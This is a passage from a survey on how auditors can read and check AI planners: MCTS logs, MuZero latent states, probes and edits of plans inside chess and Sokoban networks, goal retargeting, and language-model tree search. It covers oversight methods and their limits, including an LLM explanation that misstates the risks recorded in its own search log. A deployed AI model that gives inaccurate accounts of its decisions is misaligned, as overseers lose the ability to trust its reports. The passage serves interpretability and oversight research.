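| Action | Average value | Risk in the data lines | Risk in the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
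| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | 58.4% | not given |
| Down | −0.789 | 78.4% | 34.1% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The prose and the data contradict each other about Down. According to the prose, the agent rejected Down because of its high risk of 34.1%, but that would make Down much safer than Left, at 58.4%. In the data, Down is the most dangerous of the three moves. A user who read only the prose could wrongly conclude that the agent had rejected a fairly safe move.

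The game's rules support the data. On the standard FrozenLake map, square 6 has holes to its left and right. An agent that tries to move down slides sideways two-thirds of the time, so it has a 67% chance of falling into a hole on that step alone. If Lu and colleagues used this map, the risk of moving down can't be 34.1%.

The explanation also presents risk as a cause of the decision, which is doubtful because standard MCTS selects a move by visits and average values, and risk matters only through its effect on those numbers. Left and Right also have similar risks, at 58.4% and 60.0%, and similar averages. The explanation gives a visit count only for Left, so a user can't judge how much evidence supports the difference in averages.

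Lu and colleagues criticize the explanation for being long and leaving out some available actions, but do not mention the contradictory risks. The explanation would probably pass their keyword check, since it mentions both the action and the risk.

This example shows how a language model can summarize an accurate log incorrectly. The tree may have recorded the risk correctly, and the error may have entered only when the language model described it. The data lines let a reader catch the mistake, but the language model wrote those lines too, so an auditor should compare them with the saved tree. A program could check every number this way, or insert the numbers directly from the tree so that the language model doesn't have to copy them.

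Checking numbers would not catch every error. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split language models' comments on 325 chess moves into small claims and checked them with chess software. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong. Access to a chess engine and other tools reduced this to 9.2%, and error rates across four models with tools ranged from 7.5% to 14.4%. Most of the remaining errors concerned tactics, such as whether an attack works or whether the opponent has a defence. GPT-5.4 with tools recognized bad moves almost perfectly, so it could report the engine's verdict far more reliably than explain it.

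A second language model does not reliably catch errors in an explanation. In a study by Hebbar and colleagues, a simpler language model judge gave a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5 to 39.8% of the 264 comments in which at least half of the checked claims were wrong. Even their own judge, which used chess tools, sometimes misread correct output.

Users can check even less of an explanation when no search tree is saved. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a language model, QUEEN, on explanations that combine its own analyses of the positions after several candidate moves. QUEEN plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and writes a reason and a predicted line for each move. A chess engine can test whether the move and the line are good, but there is no record of a search to check the reason against.

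## MuZero: a search tree whose states cannot be read

The systems that explain search trees in plain language need nodes that stand for situations people can recognize, such as a square on a frozen lake. In DeepMind's MuZero, each node is instead a latent state, a list of learned numbers. An auditor can see which actions the search tried and how it scored them, but not what situation each resulting state represents.

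### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules of a game to work out the position after each move, to leave out illegal moves and to stop searching when the game ends. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced these uses of the rules with a learned model, because many real problems have no exact rules or simulator to search with. The model has three parts:

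- The *representation function* h turns what the system observes, such as a Go board or recent frames of a video game, into a latent state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The *dynamics function* g is the transition model. It takes a latent state and an action and gives a predicted reward and the next latent state: r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁).
- The *prediction function* f gives the priors and the value estimate for a latent state: p₁, v₁ = f(s₁).

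MuZero uses these functions to run nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero. To train them, the developers take a stretch of recorded play, encode its first observation and apply g to the next five actions in the recording. At each step they compare the predicted reward with the real one, the value estimate with the later results, and the priors with the visit counts from the search. They never compare the latent state with the real situation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

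*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook, calls such a model value-equivalent, meaning that it has to predict rewards and values correctly but does not have to reproduce the picture. It can therefore leave out details that do not affect the score, such as the background of a video game. With such a model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

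### What remains in the log

For each branch, MuZero stores the prior, the visit count, the average value, the predicted reward and the next latent state. Anyone with these numbers can recompute which branch the search had to visit next. But nobody can check the latent state, which in Go consists of 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, or 92,416 numbers for every node.

A person who knows the rules of Go can play out a branch's moves on a real board. This shows which position the node should represent, but not whether the model has kept track of it. The model might still treat a captured stone as present. Without rules or a simulator, an auditor can't even work out what the position should be, or run the kind of rule-based checks used on the Tug of War agent.

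The tree can also contain impossible futures. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root and elsewhere relies on the network to give them low priors. Its search can continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

### Two latent states for one situation

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero with latent states of only four or eight numbers, then projected these states into three dimensions to draw them. They used two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar).

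In MountainCar, the drawings showed that MuZero had recovered much of the task's real structure (the car's position and speed) without being trained to. It had also stretched this space so that situations with similar values lay close together.

The researchers then plotted the same successful drive as two paths through the latent space. For one path, they encoded each real observation with h. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and used g to predict the later states from the same actions. The paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a different region. The same situation can therefore have different latent states depending on whether h encoded it or g predicted it. A probe trained only on encoded observations could be inaccurate on the predicted states, which make up the whole tree below the root.

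This mismatch did not necessarily ruin the plans. In a "blindfold" test, the agents saw the real situation only at intervals and relied on imagined states in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with one real observation every ten steps. A version with an extra training penalty that pulled the two paths together solved it with one every 200 steps, although this result comes from a single run.

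### Errors grow with depth and with unlikely actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model's predictions without trying to read its states. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given series of actions, they measured

error = | Σ γᵏ · (real reward at step k) − Σ γᵏ · (predicted reward at step k) |

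where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. They could compute the real rewards because all three tasks have simulators.

For the actions MuZero itself would take, the error was close to zero over short horizons. It grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The researchers then tried every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely MuZero was to take a series, the larger the error, probably because the model learns from recorded play, which contains few examples of actions MuZero avoids.

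He and colleagues also ran the search with equal priors for all actions. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. MuZero's prior therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search among the actions for which the model's predictions are most accurate.

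### Pictures decoded from the tree

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network alongside MuZero to turn its latent states back into boards or screens. They did this for 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few simulated moves but were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and the ball in Breakout could be missing even from the decoded picture of the current screen. Boards and screens from early in training, which had become rare by the end, were also decoded less accurately. An auditor is therefore likely to get the worst pictures in unusual situations, where they may be most needed.

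The researchers decoded part of a Gomoku search tree and found that legal positions were clear but impossible ones were blurry, including one in which a player had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value estimate still correctly favored Black. Across 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Play after defeat had distorted a ranking in the Tug of War tree, but it did little harm here, so an impossible position does not always mean that the value estimate is wrong.

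A blurry picture is also ambiguous, because the decoder was trained only on real positions and might fail on an illegal one whatever the latent state contains. The prediction function computes values from the latent state and doesn't use the picture, so even a clear picture doesn't explain a value.

Guei and colleagues also investigated why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. In Go, individual value estimates became less accurate with depth, but some were too high and others too low, so averaging them reduced the error. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction, and averaging made no significant difference. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman play got worse once searches reached thousands of simulations.

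The decoder had little effect on playing strength. MuZero scored slightly higher with it in both board games and in Ms. Pacman, and slightly lower in Breakout and Pong. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that training MuZero to reproduce its observations left its performance in five tasks largely unchanged.

### Asking about a rejected action

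These results matter most when someone asks why MuZero did not take a particular action. As in any MCTS tree, a rejected action usually has few visits. If the policy also rarely takes it, the model's predictions about it are less accurate than its predictions about the chosen action. The log records the low visit count but not the larger prediction error.

In AlphaZero, an auditor could add visits to the rejected action and get a better-supported estimate of its value, subject to the evaluator's errors. In MuZero, the extra visits also go deeper into futures the model predicts poorly, so the action's average value may stabilize without becoming more accurate.

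If a simulator exists, using it is safer than relying on the model alone. The auditor can take the rejected action in the simulator, as He and colleagues did, and compare the real outcome with the predicted one.

Exact states alone would not solve the problem. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator but replaced the usual search with one that tried all actions equally and chose the one with the highest value, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, five steps of this search tried each of the five actions once, and the agent did substantially worse than its prior alone. The researchers conclude that the value estimates are less accurate after unlikely actions too. An auditor should therefore continue the simulation until real rewards arrive instead of stopping after one step and trusting the value estimate.

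### How much the search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues measured what planning adds to MuZero in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. They trained versions that used the full search for some purposes but not others, and scored them on a scale where 0 is the performance of an untrained network and 100 is that of the full MuZero.

| Use of the full search | Median score |
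|---|---|
| None, with only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| To compute what the policy network should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Once training was over, an agent that picked actions from its policy network alone kept about 90% of the full score in the median task. Two tasks were clear exceptions. In 9-by-9 Go, the agent won 72% of games against the program Pachi with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, it kept only a third of its score without search. Some of the loss may have come from agents without search drawing their actions at random according to the priors.

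Deep trees also mattered less than expected. When the researchers limited the search to two steps during training, the policy networks were about as strong as before in most tasks, and they remained reasonably good even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but they hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between games. In Go, MuZero played better the longer it searched, up to 100 times as long as in training. In Atari games, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and the policy network played well on its own.

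### Does the tree decide or confirm?

If a policy network alone would usually have chosen the same action, the tree may reveal little about the choice. The search could be confirming the network's existing preference, and the reasons for that preference are as hidden as they would be without search.

An auditor can check this from an ordinary log, even when the states are unreadable. For each decision, compare the action with the highest prior with the action that received the most visits. Then compute

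overrule rate = decisions in which the two actions differ / all decisions

KataGo's choice of Q5 counts as a confirmation, because Q5 had the highest prior and the most visits. AlphaGo's move 37 counts as an overrule. The log must contain the priors from before the program added any random noise at the root, or the noise will produce false overrules.

Neither Hamrick and colleagues nor He and colleagues report the overrule rate. The nearest measure is from He and colleagues, who calculated how far the visit distribution moved from the priors in their Cart Pole experiments. That distance can't replace the overrule rate. If two actions have priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and visit shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the search has shifted 30% of the weight without changing the choice. If the priors are 0.55 and 0.45 and the visit shares are 0.45 and 0.55, it has shifted only 10% but reversed the choice.

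MuZero trains its policy network to imitate the search, so the overrule rate should fall as the network learns, even if everything it learns comes from the search. A low rate therefore would not mean that the search was useless. But the tree for the decision under review would not show the reasons for the network's current preferences, which would have come from millions of searches during training.

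When the search confirms the action with the highest prior, the result is more informative if the other actions received many visits and scored clearly lower. If all actions have the same average value, the selection formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so the favorite gets the most visits without any support from the values.

The rate also does not show whether the overrules were right, since an error in the model can make a bad action look better than the one the prior favored. If a simulator is available, an auditor can play out both actions for each overrule and count how often the search improved the choice. Overrules are also a sensible place to start an audit because the tree demonstrably changed the action in those decisions.

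### Thinker: visible predictions and a learned choice

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) presents an agent whose imagined futures people can watch. Before each real action, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model, which predicts an image of each situation. It can look up to five steps ahead and can return to the present situation at any time to try something else.

In one Sokoban example, the agent imagined four short plans that pushed different boxes towards their targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves. The predicted images were nearly perfect, so a person could check whether each push was possible. The agent solved about 95% of levels, compared with 57% for the same learning method without the imagined steps. Versions whose model did not predict images, including one with MuZero's type of model, did worse.

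However, Thinker replaces the fixed search rule with a learned network that selects which futures to imagine and which real action to take, so an auditor can't recompute the choice from visits and values as in MuZero. The predicted images may not explain the choice either, because that network receives a summary of the tree and the model's internal numbers, not the images. The part of the model that estimates values does receive the images, but Chung and colleagues note that it can learn to ignore them when they are inaccurate. A mistake that a person sees in an image might therefore have had no effect on the decision.

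### Readable and latent planners in 2026

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose states consist of concepts that people can interpret. The paper reports much more robust planning than with other models, including in situations unlike those in training. But someone has to write down in formal logic which states are valid and how they can follow one another, which is hard outside well-understood problems.

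Another approach uses code. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes an earlier system, WorldCoder, which plans with a transition model that language models write as a program. The paper itself explores agents that read a world model's source code and write a program to control their actions. People can read and test these programs, but the control program doesn't have to produce a search tree.

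*Representation World Model (2026)*, by contrast, constructs plans directly in a learned representation space. MuZero's successors, such as EfficientZero and Stochastic MuZero, also search over latent states. *TACIT (2026)* presents a maze solver whose intermediate states are visible images. It describes latent states as possibly more efficient but opaque without extensive probing. The visible images could still mislead an auditor, because the evidence suggests that the solver takes in the maze as a whole instead of planning step by step.

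These few examples do not show that strong planners are moving towards readable states overall. However, the experiments with decoders and with Thinker suggest that developers can add predictions people can view without losing much performance, at least in games.

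## Networks that plan without a written tree

In most tasks, MuZero's policy network did almost as well without search. A network that plays this well on its own may have learned to work out future moves internally. If auditors could read and edit that internal plan, a pure policy might be almost as easy to oversee as a system with a search tree. Researchers have tried to read and edit such plans in a chess network and in agents that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

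### Reading and editing a plan inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose a network that plays Sokoban keeps two activations, a and b, for every square of the board. A researcher records many games and notes, for every square and moment, whether the agent later pushed a box to the right from that square. Fitting a simple rule to these records might give

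score = 2a + b

where a score above 5 means "will push right". This rule is a linear probe. On a square where a and b are both 1, the score is 3, so the probe predicts no push to the right.

The researcher can then test whether the network uses these activations. Adding the probe's weights (2 and 1) to the activations changes them from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and raises the score to 8. If the agent now pushes the box to the right, the activations help control its route. If it behaves as before, the probe has found information that the network holds but does not use in this way. In another kind of intervention, activation patching, the researcher copies in activations from a run on a different input and measures how much the output changes.

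A probe can also be accurate because it works out the answer itself. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also guards against this problem in agents that navigate a grid by using a probe that predicts every step of a plan at once, because a probe that predicted one step after another could just continue a path it had already started.

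### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Lc0's policy network with the tree search switched off. The network alone has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

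They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also removed the puzzles that the stronger network failed, because they would not have known which line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

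The researchers focused on the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Given the square where the first move lands, their probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

For the intervention, the researchers altered each board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

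Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested every other square except the altered square and the first move's landing square. Replacing the activations on the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

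Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It is one number among about 1.5 million similar ones. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

These results cover a small set of tactical positions, and Jenner's informal impression is that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. Much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, where it may rely more on rules of thumb. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. Jenner describes the results as "only mildly useful for AI safety" in a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

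The experiments followed a single line of play, so they did not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that have two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

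The mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and mattered less in other puzzles. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, which a search tree, by contrast, would list explicitly, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. Cruz concludes that the results cannot settle whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

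### A correct plan that the network does not follow

A network may not act on a plan that can be read from its middle layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations of each layer of Lc0's network into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final output ranked another move higher.

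The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The look-ahead still worked in them. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection between the third and first moves again reduced the probability of the winning move. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

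Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference for safety therefore probably causes many of the failures.

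An auditor who read the correct line from a middle layer of the network would have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues could not have noticed the problem, because they kept only puzzles that the network solved.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban suits this research because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a design called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. They learn by trial and error, without a transition model or an explicit search tree. The network keeps a memory for every square of the board and, in the main version, updates it three times before each action.

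Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded two features for each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction.

Each probe reads 32 activations from one square and has only 160 weights, so it can do little to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded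 plan became more accurate.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on hard standard levels. Their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, and that its plan improved faster than usual while it did so. An observer who saw only the actions would probably have taken the circling for wasted movement.

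### How well edits changed the route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. Without interference, the agent took the short one. They edited its memory to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to point the agent or box towards the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

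| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes were clearly better, but random edits also worked about 30% of the time in most columns. In such simple levels, disturbing the network was sometimes enough to push the agent off the short route.

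The hard levels gave weaker results. Using the box probe, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a single move in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. With the probe of the agent's own path, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, far below those in the handcrafted levels.

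Researchers also had to keep applying the edits. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues repeated their "never" edits at every step. Returning to a better plan helps a puzzle agent recover from errors, but it would hinder an operator who wanted to steer the agent away from its preferred route with one correction.

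### Reading the plan without a probe

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how the network builds the plan. They inspected by hand all 96 channels of the network's memory, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 channels store future routes directly, so a person can read much of the plan without training a probe. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

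The network extends these routes one square at a time from boxes and targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. This is a form of pruning, but it leaves no permanent record, so an auditor would have to save the activations during each update to see the rejected route.

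Clearing the stored contents of the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Edits to the channels that hold only the next action and pass it to the output had the highest success rate, 99.7%. That figure is weak evidence about the long-term plan, because editing these channels is close to editing the action itself.

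The study also helps explain the earlier probes' failures. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with future moves but did not control them. In addition, the agent's own path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the tests had included both situations. Even after this unusually detailed work on a network with about 1.3 million weights, 21 of the 96 channels remained unlabeled.

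### The proposal to retarget the search

If a network contains a search process, developers might be able to change what it searches for. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the internal search process and the network's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, then make that concept the target of the search. The network would keep its planning skill but use it for the chosen goal.

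The proposal assumes that the network contains a search process whose goal can be replaced, and that the network has a usable concept of the desired goal. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail. He also writes that developers would still have to choose the right goal, and that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts the first assumption. Search takes a lot of computation, so training may favour networks that rely mainly on rules of thumb. A network might use these rules to generate ten plans, which would be most of the work, and then choose the best. Giving it a new goal would then change only which of the ten it picks, and all ten would still come from rules suited to the old goal.

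Another commenter illustrates this objection with Stockfish. Someone could change its search goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. But Stockfish is fast because it uses rules that estimate whether a move helps to win, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal. Wentworth replies that many rules of thumb depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps to find a path between any two points.

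The second assumption also has a problem. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a forum post, argues that a network's concepts of things people care about could be very fuzzy. A search aimed at a fuzzy concept might satisfy it in a way nobody intended.

The Sokoban agent offers some evidence on these objections because researchers know roughly how its search works. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's route, but it still pursued its original goal of putting every box on a target. Its preference for short routes would be hard to retarget. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the route channels do not store route length as a quantity to minimize. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner during the search. A developer would have to alter the process that builds the routes, since there is no separate goal to replace.

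Two papers from November 2026 edit goals in larger networks. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) locates the parts of a language model that carry its current sub-goal and copies their activations from one prompt into another. *Editing the Goal* (2026) changes the internal representation of the goal word in a robot's instruction without changing the text. Both methods take the replacement from runs with another prompt, so they need a prompt that already produces the desired goal. Taking a replacement from another run is much easier than finding a concept such as "what the user really wants".

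A system with an explicit tree makes part of this task simple, because its evaluator is a separate component that a developer can replace. But Shah's objection still applies to its policy network. The priors would continue to favour moves that served the old goal, so the search might rarely visit the best moves for the new one.

### Effort, certainty and coverage

An explicit search records its plan in a tree, so the developer only has to save the tree. To read a plan inside a network, researchers have to guess which features the network represents, collect examples with known answers, and train probes for that particular network. Most of this work is upfront, because a small trained probe takes little compute to run.

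AI systems may soon do much of the work of finding plans inside networks. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. Without internet access, the agents rediscovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings by Bush and colleagues. They did better at decoding features than at interventions, and they missed the finding that the network plans from both boxes and targets. They also had some help, because the question suggested what to look for.

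An auditor can also be more certain of the link between plan and action in a written tree, because they can recompute the choice from the record. For an internal plan, the evidence is a success rate, such as 49.3% or 86.3%, and the forgotten chess puzzles show that a network can compute a plan and then not follow it.

Researchers can steer a network successfully and still misunderstand its plan. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, changed the outputs of two language models by adding vectors to their activations. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change between the two tasks. The edits worked to a considerable degree, but they did not recreate the state that the models normally use.

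Explicit search trees and probes differ most in coverage. A search leaves a tree for every decision, although it may have pruned the important branch. The chess results come from 2.5% of a set of puzzles, and the mechanism changes from one type of position to another. If a probe finds no plan in a new position, the network may not have one, or it may store the plan in a form the probe can't detect. The Sokoban probes cover every square at every step, but they depend on a small board where each part of the network's memory corresponds to a place, and few real tasks are laid out this way.

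### Planning inside a hybrid's networks

The chess network in these studies normally supplies the priors for Lc0's tree search, so the full engine may plan both inside the network and in the tree. Suppose the network works out a sacrifice, a forced capture and a checkmate, and gives the sacrifice a prior of 0.9. After one visit to the sacrifice, the written tree contains only the position that follows it. The log records the high prior but not the capture and checkmate that justified it. An auditor might conclude that the engine had looked one move ahead when its network had looked three moves ahead.

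The value estimates may contain hidden planning too. The published abstract of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* places the look-ahead in Lc0's "policy and value network", and the policy and value outputs come from the same layers. The value at a leaf of the tree may therefore already include an estimate of what happens several moves later, along a line that the log does not record.

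Like MuZero's policy network, the network is trained to imitate earlier searches. Anticipating future moves helps it do this, so training encourages it to look ahead. Some of the planning that once took place in a readable tree may therefore move into the network, where an auditor needs probes to find it.

Hidden planning can also mislead an auditor about why a prior is low. In the forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, and later layers pushed it down. A log would show only the low final prior, so an auditor could conclude that the network had missed the move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers such moves if it searches long enough. It needed less search with priors from the second-to-last layer than with the normal priors, although the last layer helped in puzzles that the network already solved.

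The tree can correct these errors because it applies the evaluator to the positions after each move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move its policy preferred. A search that compared just those two positions would usually have chosen correctly, and its log would have recorded the disagreement between the policy and the value estimates.

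These studies do not measure how much of a full engine's decision comes from planning inside its network. An auditor could estimate this by disrupting the activations for a future move, running the tree search again and comparing the visit counts. If the engine's choice changed even though the disrupted move had barely appeared in the original tree, that tree would have left out part of the plan.

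## Language model agents that search over written steps

Researchers needed probes to read the plans inside Lc0's network and the Sokoban agents. A language model can write its steps in ordinary words, and a short program can arrange them in a tree with a score for each. People can read this tree without a decoder or any knowledge of Go. However, the scores usually come from a language model too, and a clearly written step may leave out the real reason for taking it.

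### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 search for solutions to puzzles. One was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A solution takes three steps, and the search treats each step the same way:

1. *Proposal.* The model receives the remaining numbers and writes several possible next steps, such as "13 − 9 = 4", with the numbers left afterwards.
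2. *Scoring.* The model judges whether those numbers can still make 24 and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It judges each proposal three times.
3. *Selection.* A controller, which is ordinary code, keeps the five best branches and drops the rest.

The language model serves as both the policy network and the evaluator. It is also the transition model, because it writes down which numbers remain.

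On 100 fairly hard games, the search solved 74%. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote its steps in a single chain, and about 60% of those chains had failed at the first step. Keeping one branch instead of five cut the search's success rate to 45%.

### A good branch with a bad score

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes three first steps, and the controller keeps two.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Model's score | Controller |
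|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 | impossible | drops it |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | No | maybe | keeps it |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | No | maybe | keeps it |

The scorer missed the solution in the first row, and this version of the search never returns to a dropped branch, so it spends its remaining steps on two dead ends. An auditor with the full log can find the mistake by simple arithmetic. If the log contained only the branches that the controller kept, the auditor would see only the dead ends and might conclude that the model had never proposed a good step.

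In small crosswords, the controller followed the most promising word first. If the model judged that any remaining clue had become impossible to fill, the controller dropped the branch and went back to try another word. Yao and colleagues found that the model sometimes rejected correct words because it didn't recognize them. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

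With pruning, the search solved 4 of 20 crosswords. Without pruning, it reached the correct solution in four, including three that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. But it submitted only one of the four as its answer, and its share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%. The scorer's pruning helped overall, even though it removed some correct solutions.

### Language Agent Tree Search

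The controller in *Tree of Thoughts* drops a branch for good after a low score. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced it with a form of MCTS that can come back. Their agents also act while they search, for example by looking up Wikipedia pages or clicking through a simulated shop. The method, LATS for short, repeats six operations:

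1. *Selection.* The controller follows the branches with the highest selection scores to the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* The model writes several possible actions, usually five. The environment carries out each one and returns a result, such as the text of a web page.
3. *Evaluation.* The model reads each result and scores the progress so far.
4. *Simulation.* The agent continues from the most promising node until the attempt ends.
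5. *Backing up.* The controller carries the outcome back along the path and updates the averages.
6. *Reflection.* After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and later attempts include this note in their prompts.

The selection score is

score = V + w · √(ln N / n)

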